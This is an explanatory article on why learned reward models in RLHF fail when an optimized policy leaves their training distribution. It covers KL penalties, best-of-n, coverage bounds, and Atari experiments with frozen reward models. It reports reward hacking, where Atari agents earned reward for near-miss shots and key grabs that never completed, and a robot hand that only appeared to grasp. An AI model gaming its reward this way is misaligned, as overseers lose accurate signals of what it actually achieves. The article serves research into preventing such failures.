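# How learned reward models fail when an agent leaves the data they were trained on

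## What a reward model learns, and from which behavior

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how much people would approve of a piece of behavior. Its input may be a chatbot's answer, a position in a video game or a second of a simulated robot's movement, and its output is a single number. Developers use this number as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, tries different actions and shifts toward those that earn more reward. The rule the agent uses to choose its actions (or, for a language model, its responses) is its policy. When the reward model is trained on human judgments, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

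People can judge only a sample of an agent's behavior, and the reward model learns from those judgments. As training changes the agent, it starts to do things outside that sample, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Some of its scores will be too low and others too high. The overestimates cause most of the harm because the agent moves toward high scores. Past a certain point, the predicted reward may keep rising while the true reward, based on the judges' actual preferences, falls. Researchers call this overoptimization.

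### Why anyone learns a reward

An agent playing an Atari game can use the score as its reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, point out that ordering food, answering email and running a business have no built-in score. Writing a reward by hand is hard even for a modest task. A robot that scrambles an egg would need a reward computed from its sensor readings, and the right formula is far from clear, though almost anyone can recognize a decent scrambled egg.

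A person could in principle reward a robot directly, but reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too many for a person to supervise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment and trained a network to judge the rest. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

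### From comparisons to scores

For language models, the procedure starts with a base policy, usually a model trained to imitate example answers. Developers draw a prompt, have the base policy generate two responses, and ask a judge which is better. They repeat this until they have a large set of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

To turn the choices into scores, they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score R, and the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depends on the gap between the two scores:

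P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Equal scores mean even odds. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win.

The network starts with arbitrary scores, and training adjusts them to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. The quantity it minimizes is the cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is

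loss = −log P(winner preferred to loser)

averaged over all the pairs. Suppose the network puts one response two points ahead. If the judge agreed, the pair adds 0.13 to the total before averaging; if the judge chose the other response, it adds 2.13, and training pushes the two scores toward each other.

For agents that act over time, Christiano and colleagues showed judges pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and defined a clip's score as the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps. They also assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

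In the last step, reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the reward model scores its actions, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A language model normally starts this step as a copy of the base policy.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so comparisons can determine only differences. Adding five points to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. With language models, the scores are even less constrained, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The network could add a different constant for each prompt without changing its loss. This does little harm, since the policy only has to choose among responses to the same prompt.

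A more important gap is that comparisons don't constrain the reward for steps that can't be reached from the starting states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is true even with unlimited comparisons of every reachable, complete course of behavior. The gap does no harm in the original environment, since the agent can't reach those steps either. But if the same reward model is used in an environment where very different states are reachable, its scores there will mostly reflect the learning algorithm's built-in bias toward some fits over others. Real datasets contain a finite number of comparisons, often from a single policy, so they also barely constrain the reward in states that the agent could reach but the base policy hardly ever did.

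### The sampled distribution

The comparisons used to train a reward model come from a particular distribution of behavior. For a language model, this distribution depends on how often each prompt appears and how likely the base policy is to give each response to that prompt. As long as developers keep the same set of prompts, training the language model changes only how likely each response is.

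An agent that acts over time also changes the situations it faces. The probability of a sequence of states and actions is the probability of the starting state, multiplied at every step by the policy's probability of choosing that action and the environment's probability of moving to the next state. A robot that turns left at the first door, where the base policy always turned right, may spend the rest of its time in rooms that the reward model has no data on. Small disagreements add up too. If an agent has a 99% chance of making the base policy's choice at each step, its chance of making the same choice at all 500 steps is under 1%.

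In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained. When they collected them only at the beginning, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to rallies that repeated indefinitely. They attributed this failure to the change in which states the agent visited, since the network had learned only part of the true reward from the early comparisons.

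### Distribution shift and the faults that resemble it

Distribution shift is the difference between the behavior sampled to train the reward model and the behavior it later has to score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, expresses the resulting loss of accuracy as the gap between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the kind of responses it learned from and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's responses. Length is a standard example. If longer answers usually won in the sample, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. This may work tolerably among answers of the usual length, but length is a very poor guide to the quality of an answer ten times as long.

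Leike and colleagues gave an early formulation of the problem in 2018, under the heading "Feedback distribution". They wanted the reward model to be accurate on states the agent has never visited, so that it could encourage the agent to explore good courses of action and deter it from bad ones before it tries them. They thought distribution shift was more serious for the reward model than for the policy, because further training can sometimes rescue a policy if the reward model is intact. They had no principled solution. As stopgaps, they suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing those to a person, or widening the training data to cover every relevant case.

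Under distribution shift, a reward model's scores can be wrong outside its training data even when every label is right. Other failures come from the labels themselves, and it is easy to confuse the two. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) collects agreement rates from three language-model projects, in which judges agreed with one another, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness and some from differences in taste. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, lists label noise, preference ambiguity and distribution shift as separate problems. Labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand whose judges saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the judges and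 the object, where it looked as if it was reaching for the object. The reward model had learned its judges' opinions correctly, but those opinions were mistaken.

A network may also be too small to fit its data. It then makes mistakes even on ordinary pairs from the sampled distribution, which a simple test will reveal and a larger network is the obvious way to fix. In practice, limited capacity and distribution shift make each other worse. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that no setting of the network's parameters reproduces the human reward exactly. Training then finds the parameters that best fit the base policy's responses, and these are generally a poor fit for a later policy's responses. Even unlimited comparisons from the base policy would not fix this. A large enough network would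 avoid this problem if it had unlimited data that included every response, but it would still have trouble with a real dataset, which leaves out most possible responses.

Hand-written rewards fail differently, because their authors can leave something out. A cleaning robot that earns points for each crumb it removes from the table can earn full marks by sweeping the crumbs onto the floor, if the author of the reward forgot about the floor. The formula applies the same rule in familiar and unfamiliar states, so the author has to rewrite it to fix the problem. A reward model may have learned that crumbs on the floor are bad, if the judges saw some, and still give absurd scores in a kitchen unlike any they saw.

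Distribution shift is also easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization, which comes from optimizing too hard for a signal that only approximates the goal. Developers can catch overfitting by testing the reward model on comparisons held out from training, but if those comparisons come from the same distribution as the training data, they will not reveal a failure outside it. Casper and colleagues note that overoptimization is hard to detect during training without new labels from the region the policy is exploring.

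More labels from the original distribution will not do much to reduce the mismatch between the reward model's data and the policy's current behavior. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats this mismatch as a separate error term. In its analysis, additional comparisons can improve the fit on the sampled distribution, while comparisons closer to the policy's current behavior can reduce the mismatch. The paper does not give a rule for dividing a labeling budget between the two.

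### Two ways out of the data

A language model usually leaves the data gradually. Before its first update it is the base policy, and the reward model is scoring just the kind of response it learned from. Each update then carries it a little further away. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. To compute it, one takes responses that the new policy writes and averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each is under the new policy than under the base policy:

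KL = average of [log P_new(response) − log P_base(response)]

The distance between two policies is in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Identical policies are zero nats apart. A policy that always gives a response the base policy gave one time in a hundred is 4.6 nats from the base policy.

Developers can limit this movement with a KL penalty. The penalty lowers the reward by β times the KL divergence between the policy and the base policy, where β is a number the developers choose, so moving further away is worthwhile only if it raises scores enough. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert shows that the best policy under this penalty multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by exp(R/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. A response that was rare at first can still become common if its score is high enough, and the penalty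 is the same whether the high score is deserved or a mistake. Several training recipes of 2026, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the penalty. Lambert connects its smaller role to the spread of verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer and overoptimization is much less of a problem. Overoptimization remains a concern where a learned reward model still supplies the score.

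Best-of-n is a gentler form of optimization that doesn't train the policy further. The developer draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Because every candidate comes from the base policy, the resulting distribution stays fairly close to it, with a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 3.6 for n = 100. Lambert observes that reinforcement learning typically moves the distribution much further. But picking the highest of a hundred scores still tends to select responses that the reward model overrates.

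An agent can also start outside the reward model's training data. This happens when the agent is trained from random weights, with no base policy, and the comparisons came from a competent agent. Its first attempts are already unlike the behavior in the comparisons, and it may learn later behavior by a route that nobody sampled. A KL penalty helps little here, because a policy that stays close to a random one stays incompetent. Best-of-n also helps little when all n candidates are bad.

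How much the new agent's behavior differs from the training data depends on how the data was collected. Christiano and colleagues drew their first clips from an untrained policy and kept collecting as it improved, so their comparisons included a lot of clumsy play. A second agent trained from scratch on the finished reward model would therefore start with behavior similar to some of that data. But it would soon make different mistakes, and if the reward model were frozen (given no further training), nobody would correct its scores for the new behavior. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari run of this kind, in which the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

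## A worked example: one rare response that the reward model overrates

Suppose a language model can answer a prompt in only three ways. The base policy produces response A with probability 0.6, response B with probability 0.399 and response C with probability 0.001. The true rewards are 0.5 for A, 0.7 for B and 0 for C. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 1.0.

By the usual measures, this is an excellent reward model. Its mean absolute error, weighting each response by how often the base policy gives it, is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. Only about one pair in 500 would include C, so the model would rank nearly every pair correctly. If developers tested it on 1,000 fresh responses from the base policy, there would be a 37% chance that C did not appear. Yet an optimizer that always picks the response with the top score would choose C every time and get a true reward of 0,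 while a random draw from the base policy gets 0.579 on average.

### The rise and fall under best-of-n

Best-of-n covers the ground between those two extremes. C has the highest score, so it wins whenever it turns up among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n. A wins only if all n draws are A, which has probability 0.6^n. B wins the rest of the time. Working out the averages gives

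true reward = 0.7 × 0.999^n − 0.2 × 0.6^n

learned score = 1 − 0.3 × 0.999^n − 0.2 × 0.6^n

| n | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | True reward | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.579 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 13.0% | 86.6% | 0.4% | 0.671 | 0.675 |
| 16 | 0.0% | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| 64 | 0.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 0.657 | 0.719 |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0.257 | 0.890 |

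At first, extra draws mostly replace A with B, and each replacement raises the true reward by 0.2. This gain shrinks quickly because each draw cuts the chance of A by 40%, leaving it at 0.6% by n = 10. Each draw also adds roughly a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of C, and the true reward falls by 0.7 each time C replaces B. True reward peaks at 0.692 when n = 10, and from n = 190 onward best-of-n does worse than a single random draw. The learned score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see nothing wrong. Experiments on language models have produced curves of the same shape.

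The rarity of C has little effect on where the peak falls but a large effect on when the damage becomes serious. If C were ten times rarer, the peak would move only from n = 10 to n = 14, but best-of-n would stay ahead of a random draw until n reached about 1,900. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. A fault confined to the top fraction δ of the scores can change the expected reward by at most n × δ times the range of possible rewards, so it has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, which is 1,000 for C. The paper also proves that if true reward rises and then falls as the score increases, as it does here (0.5, 0.7, 0), the best-of-n curve can't have more than one peak.

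The fall doesn't depend on a single freakish response. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both kinds of answer have bell-shaped score distributions, and correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more. With few draws, the averages decide the contest and best-of-n improves. With many draws, the wider spread wins. The incorrect answers catch up at roughly

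n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If the means are one point apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the turning point is about 7. If the larger standard deviation is 1.25 instead, the turning point is about 3,000. So a modest error in estimating the standard deviations would make a prediction of the turning point nearly useless.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so C would do the same harm if it had scored 0.71. Under a KL penalty, the size of the error also matters, because the policy weights each response by exp(R/β). As β shrinks, the true reward of the best policy under the penalty also rises and then falls. It peaks at about 0.64 near β = 0.11 and drops to 0.35 at β = 0.05, where C is as likely as B. If C had scored 0.71, it would not have caught up with B until β fell below 0.002.

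### From error on the sample to error under the policy

The top and bottom rows of the table differ in how often the policy gives C relative to the base policy. The density ratio, P_new(y) / P_base(y), measures this for a response y. A policy that always gives C has a density ratio of 1 / 0.001 = 1,000 on that response. The base policy covers the new policy well if none of the new policy's density ratios is large.

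The ratio converts an error measured on the sample into an error under the new policy. Write e(y) for the absolute difference between the learned and true rewards of y. Then

average error under the new policy = sum of P_new(y) × e(y)

= sum of P_base(y) × [P_new(y) / P_base(y)] × e(y)

≤ (largest density ratio) × (average error on the sample)

The second line multiplies and divides by P_base(y), and the third replaces every ratio with the largest one. In the example, the bound is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. A policy that always gives C also has an error of 1, so no smaller multiple of the sample error would be a correct bound in every case. For best-of-n, the ratio is at most n, because the chance that a response appears among n draws is at most n times its chance of appearing in one. With n = 16, the learned score can overstate the true reward by at most 0.016 on average, and in the example it overstates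 it by 0.0159.

Choosing the policy that maximizes the learned score can lose true reward compared with the best policy. The loss is at most the amount by which the reward model underrates the best policy, plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. Here the best policy always gives B, which the model scores correctly, so the whole loss comes from overrating C. The loss is 0.7, within the limit of 1.

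Theorists usually work with squared error, since that is what many training methods control. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the averages of the two squares, gives

average error under the new policy ≤ √(average density ratio × mean squared error on the sample)

where the average ratio is taken over the new policy's own responses. For the policy that always gives C this is √(1,000 × 0.001) = 1, so it is tight too. The two versions come apart when the errors are spread out. Take another reward model that is wrong by 0.001 on every response. Its mean absolute error is the same as before, so the first bound still allows an error of 1. But its mean squared error is only 0.000001, and the second bound allows an error of about 0.03. The true figure is 0.001. Squaring the errors is a way of noticing that one reward model has a single huge mistake and the other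 has none.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) apply this version to best-of-n and derive a limit on how far it can fall short of a better policy. One part of the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because more draws are likelier to include a good response. The other grows as √(n × mean squared error), because more draws also reach responses that the reward model gets wrong. The sum falls and then rises, which loosely matches the curve in the table. At n = 16, the growing part is 0.126 before constants, while the actual loss to C is 0.011.

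A better selection rule can improve on best-of-n, but its performance still depends on coverage. Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every selection algorithm and every average density ratio of at least 16 that the base policy allows. In each case, there is some true reward and some reward model with the stated error for which the algorithm falls short by at least a quarter of √(average ratio × mean squared error). They add that squared error on the base policy's responses may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's faults, so bounds based on it may be conservative.

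For an agent that acts over time, y can be a whole course of behavior or a single step, and the choice can greatly change the density ratio. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) illustrates this with an environment that has one state and two actions. If the data come from random choices and the new policy always takes the same action, the density ratio is 1,024 for a ten-step sequence but only 2 for any single step. A reward model that scores one step at a time therefore needs data on the states and actions the agent will visit, but not on every order in which it might visit them. This helps a lot, but only while the agent stays in familiar states.

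### When the base policy never gives response C

If the probability of C is instead zero and the missing 0.001 goes to B, the reward model's error on the sampled distribution falls from 0.001 to exactly 0. The model still scores C at 1.0, and a policy that always gives C still gets a true reward of 0. The density ratio for that policy is now infinite (1 divided by 0), so the bound is infinity times zero and provides no limit. Collecting more labels from the base policy wouldn't help, because every possible true reward for C fits them equally well. The models in an ensemble (several reward models whose scores developers combine) might disagree about C, which would serve as a warning, but they might also agree on the wrong score.

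An overrated response does no harm under some methods if the base policy never produces it. Best-of-n can't select such a response, because it samples only from the base policy. A KL penalty rules it out as well, because the optimal policy multiplies the response's base probability of zero by exp(R/β), and the product is zero however high the score.

An agent trained from scratch doesn't start from the base policy, and in its first minute it may enter a state that the base policy never entered. If the reward model scores that state at 1.0, nothing in the procedure stops the agent from going back to it. In a real environment, the base policy might reach the state once in a billion runs, which would make the ratio of the agent's probability of reaching it to the base policy's very large rather than infinite. With a finite dataset, the result is much the same.

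### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) work out in *The Importance of Online Data* how much coverage ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty and direct preference optimization (DPO) each need to train a language model. DPO skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It treats β × log[P_new(y) / P_base(y)], up to a constant, as the policy's implied score for y, and adjusts the policy until those scores fit the judges' choices.

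Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a single finite limit on the density ratio that holds for every response and every possible policy, so the base policy must give every response at least some fixed probability above zero. The original example meets this condition with a limit of 1,000, but the version where C has zero probability does not.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage. Their counterexample has three possible responses, and the base policy gives only two of them. They take a policy whose implied scores for those two are both slightly too low but otherwise accurate. Lower implied scores mean lower probabilities, and because probabilities must add up to one, the third response gets the remainder. The KL divergence from the base policy and the penalty are then both infinite, even though the policy fits the data almost perfectly. They show that with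 global coverage, the shortfall is at most proportional to the coverage limit times the square root of the mean squared error.

RLHF gets a similar guarantee from a weaker condition, local coverage, which limits the density ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the base policy. The weaker condition is enough because RLHF measures the KL divergence on responses that the current policy generates, so it detects drift toward unseen responses immediately, while DPO applies its penalty only to the responses in its dataset. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores are at most R in absolute value, the policy RLHF produces has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β nats from the base policy.

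That allowance can be large. With scores up to 1 and β = 0.1, it is 20 nats, and a policy that always gives C is well within it at 6.9 nats away. The local coverage limit in the example is therefore 1,000, no better than the global one.

Song and colleagues remark that a policy with a KL divergence of ε can have a density ratio as large as exp(ε / P_new(y)), because the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, and both operations shrink extreme values. Suppose a response has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which had a 37% chance under the base policy, so the whole response had a probability of about e^−100. If a new policy gives this response 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, the KL divergence is under one nat, but the density ratio is about 10^41.

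The ratio exaggerates the danger in this case. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, something the policy does 1% of the time can't lower the average by more than 0.01. This protection depends on the limit on rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that without one, some policies can have an arbitrarily high learned reward and a KL divergence close to zero while being no better than the base policy. This happens if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, loosening the penalty keeps improving the true reward.

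Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, conclude that the KL penalty is too weak and propose one that grows with the density ratio itself. Their penalty is a form of pessimism, which can give good results when the data cover just one good policy. Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF with an ordinary KL penalty can't do well under that condition.

### Worst cases and real networks

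All these bounds assume the worst about the reward model wherever the data don't rule it out. But neural networks score new responses by features they share with old ones, and often do it well. Jiang and Xie describe a way to build this into the theory. Rather than comparing probabilities, it measures coverage by how much larger the error can be under the new policy than on the data, for any function the model could have learned. If the model is linear in a set of features, the data only have to vary along the feature directions that the new policy uses. This measure can be finite even when the density ratio is infinite.

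In an example from Song and colleagues, three responses lie on a straight line in feature space, with true rewards of 10, 5.5 and 1, and the comparisons include only the first two. A linear reward model learns that moving from the first response to the second lowers the reward by 4.5. The third response is the same distance beyond the second, so the model subtracts another 4.5 and predicts its reward correctly. Song and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, training on comparisons among 50 of the responses. Both RLHF and DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50. They then ran DPO on 500 responses with no shared features, using data on only half. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses, although the data contained no information about their quality.

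The reply seems right but incomplete, because generalization can also make scores wrong. Response C presumably got its score of 1.0 that way, just as a very long answer can get a high score for its length. Shared features help only if they still correlate with quality outside the sample.

Density ratios alone can't settle the matter, because in practice they are so large that the bounds are meaningless. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites an RLHF run in which the average ratio exceeded exp(25), or about 70 billion, and measures a KL divergence of 456 nats between two sizes of Google's Gemma model. When even a tiny error on the sample is multiplied by 70 billion, the bound can't rule out any failure. Yet RLHF has produced useful chatbots, so reward models must generalize much better than the worst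 case, at least along the paths that training usually takes.

Direct measurements of the errors are more informative, and they are fairly encouraging for language models. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. Using the best sequence they found in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than the average response. In one of these, which used Eurus-RM-7B, best-of-n accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. However, these pools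 held only 32 responses per prompt. In the three-response example, true reward at n = 32 is only 0.014 below its peak, so a fault like C could easily go unnoticed in a pool of that size.

Preference data can provide some evidence before any policy is trained. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (February 2026) trains simple reward models on four datasets and scores them on the same test set. Its theory predicts that a model will generalize well when its learned score gaps are large and the training comparisons connect well to the test distribution, which can be measured for real datasets. Another dataset produced a more accurate model than the best-connected one because its score gaps were much larger.

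The decisive evidence is the true reward of the behavior that the optimized policy produces. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring this by repeatedly drawing new pairs of responses from the policy as it changes. The corresponding experiment for an agent trained from scratch is a relearning test, in which researchers freeze the reward model, train a randomly initialized agent on it, and measure the agent's true reward. If networks generalize well enough, the new agent should do about as well as the agent that was training while the labels were collected. If it earns a high learned reward and a low true one, it has found behavior that the reward model overrates, as it does response C.

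## Atari: new agents trained on frozen reward models

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score. In a side experiment, they ran the first clear relearning test by freezing the resulting reward models and training new agents on them. In three of the games, the learned reward went up while the game score collapsed. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues later turned this kind of check into a systematic method in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023).

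### How the first agents learned

Christiano and colleagues had already used six of the games (Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest). Ibarz and colleagues added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because agents rarely do well in them by trial and error alone.

To help with exploration, an expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each game, and the agent began by imitating them. It then played on its own, and the researchers cut 500 pairs of 1.7-second clips from its play for a judge to compare. In some runs they also created 1,000 pairs without asking the judge, by matching each of the agent's clips with one of the expert's and marking the expert's as better.

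After that, the agent and the reward model trained together for 500 rounds. In each round, the agent trained on the learned reward for 100,000 steps of play, the judge compared clips picked at random from that play, and the researchers trained the reward model further on all the comparisons so far. New comparisons fell from about 52 in the first round to about 5 in the last. On the schedule with the most comparisons, the judge made 6,800 over 50 million steps, or about 900 hours of play, and saw less than 1% of that play.

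In most runs, the judge was a program that chose whichever clip earned more points. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen so that neither the agent nor the reward model could read it. Agents trained this way averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye.

### The frozen test

For each game, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch for another 50 million steps. The new agent might have been expected to find the game easier, because it had the finished reward model from its first step, while the first agent had to learn from a crude one that changed every round.

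The frozen reward model did not lead to significantly better scores than joint training in any game, and it led to much worse scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the new agents greatly increased their learned reward through behavior that lowered their actual score.

If anything, the comparison favored the frozen models, since each came from the best run and the joint-training scores are averages over three runs. But each game had only one frozen model, so three failures in nine games is weak evidence of how often such failures would happen. Another run's reward model might have worked in Hero or failed in Pong.

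*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a list kept by DeepMind researchers, describes what the agents did. In Hero, the agent took shots that seemed about to hit a spider but barely missed. In Montezuma's Revenge, it seemed about to grab a key but didn't, and in Private Eye, its moves seemed to lead to capturing a suspect but didn't. DeepMind (2020) defines specification gaming as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

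All three agents earned reward for the lead-up to an event that never happened. Ibarz and colleagues connect this to poor timing in the learned reward, which generally agreed with the game score better over stretches of 1,000 steps than over 25. An agent can exploit a reward that arrives slightly too early by repeating whatever comes just before the points.

The training method allows this kind of mistake because a clip's score is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Suppose every labeled clip that shows a shot approaching a spider also shows the hit. A network that gives half a point for the approach and half for the hit fits the comparisons as well as one that gives a full point for the hit. But with the first network, an agent that misses five times earns 2.5 points, and an agent that hits once earns 1. Clips that stop between the approach and the hit could correct the mistake, but there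 may be few of them in a game where points are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, many comparisons were between two clips with no points, which the judge called a tie.

### A good fit to the wrong play

Ibarz and colleagues consider two explanations for a low score when the judge is simulated: the reward model failed to fit its data, or the agent failed to maximize the learned reward. (Human judges can also make mistakes or want something other than points.) A failure to maximize the learned reward can't explain the collapses, because that reward rose.

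Poor fit to the training data doesn't explain the failures well either. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the reward model's loss stayed fairly close to the lowest value that the ties allowed. The fit was worst in Enduro, a racing game, where the loss was more than four times the minimum, yet the frozen model didn't fail badly there. Enduro's score rises continuously with the car's speed, so the judge often preferred one of two nearly identical clips by a single point. The reward model missed many of these small differences but learned to recognize crashes, which matter far more. Selecting reward models by training loss would have accepted two of the three that failed badly and rejected the one for Enduro.

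The researchers also compared the learned reward with the game score during play by the final, jointly trained agents. With simulated labels, the two were reasonably well aligned in most games. This is good evidence about how the reward model scores those agents, but it had been trained on their clips for 500 rounds. Its training data may not have included a beginner's mistakes or the play of an expert who takes a different route through the game.

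### Why joint training held up

According to Ibarz and colleagues, joint training works because the judge can correct an exploit as soon as it makes up a significant part of the agent's play. They compare this to adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs that fool it. During joint training they saw the score drop temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but they found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models.

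The labeling schedule gives a rough idea of how quickly a correction could come. If an exploit takes up a tenth of the agent's play, it will appear in about ten of the 104 clips in the first round and about one of the ten clips in the last. An exploit that takes up 1% of play late in training would reach the judge about once every ten rounds, or once per million steps, which is still soon enough to matter in a run of 50 million. The researchers trained the reward model on 100,000 randomly drawn pairs after every round, so even among thousands of older comparisons, the new one would be drawn more than ten times before the next round.

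Picking clips at random worked well enough. Christiano and colleagues had instead trained three reward models and chosen the pairs of clips on which their predictions disagreed most, although this made performance worse on some tasks. When Ibarz and colleagues tried this method, it did no better than random choice and slowed down the reward model's updates. One possible reason random choice did as well is that it already favors whatever the agent does most, including a successful exploit that all the reward models overrate.

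One round of corrections may not be enough. In a language-model experiment, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) added about 15,000 comparisons aimed at known exploits to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the reward model. The next policy exploited the retrained model too, mostly in new ways.

### Why the new agents found different exploits

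Continued labeling explains how the first agents recovered from exploits, but not fully why the new agents failed. If the first agent in Hero had often fired near misses for reward, the judge would have seen them, and the finished reward model should have scored them correctly. So the new agent must have found something the first one rarely or never did.

The first agent's starting point may explain the failures. It had imitated an expert before the reward model was trained on any clips, so the comparisons probably included little of a beginner's clumsy play, such as missing many spiders. The three games with the worst failures were also among the four where demonstrations helped most, which fits this explanation.

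However, the paper doesn't specify whether "from scratch" means that the new agents also went without the demonstrations. The falling scores hint that they may have had them, because scores must rise before they can fall, and agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. But a finished reward model might also have guided a beginner to its first points without demonstrations. If the new agents did start by imitating the same expert, unfamiliar beginner play explains less of the failure.

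The new agents also had much longer to exploit each mistake, because the frozen reward model stayed the same for 50 million steps, while the one used in joint training changed every 100,000. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) provides some evidence that this matters. New agents did well on its repaired, frozen rewards in three simulated tasks, but in one of them, glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the repair process had used.

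Freezing the reward model and continuing to train the original agent on it would be a simple control to help separate the two explanations. If that agent's score also collapsed, the failure wouldn't require an unfamiliar starting point. If its score stayed high while a new agent's fell, the starting point would be the better explanation.

### Fixed reward models that mostly worked

A frozen reward model can also train a new agent successfully. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tried this on eight Atari games, seven of which Ibarz and colleagues had also used. For each game, Brown's team saved an agent at regular intervals during its training and recorded 12 full episodes, ranging from poor to moderately good play. They ranked the episodes by score, trained a reward model on pairs of excerpts,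 and used the frozen model to train a new agent with no further labels.

The new agent outscored the best recorded episode in seven of the eight games, and in four it scored more than twice as high. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, compared with 32 for the best recorded episode. The reward model had learned from play at many skill levels, including some of the mistakes a new agent was likely to make as it improved.

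This supports the idea that coverage of beginner play matters, but the two experiments differ in other ways. Brown and colleagues trained their agents for 50 million frames, while Ibarz and colleagues trained theirs for 200 million (50 million steps of four frames each). Brown and colleagues also squeezed the learned reward for each step into the range from 0 to 1, which limited how much an agent could gain from a single overrated screen. Their agents only had to beat a mediocre recording, which is easier than matching a jointly trained agent.

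Broad coverage wasn't enough in Hero, where the new agent scored 0 and the best recording scored 13,235. Brown and colleagues suspect that the reward model extrapolated poorly in a more complex game. In Pong, their reward model learned to give higher rewards to long games with no clear winner, similar to the endless rallies Christiano and colleagues had seen. The agent still did better than the best recording, losing by 2 points on average instead of 6.

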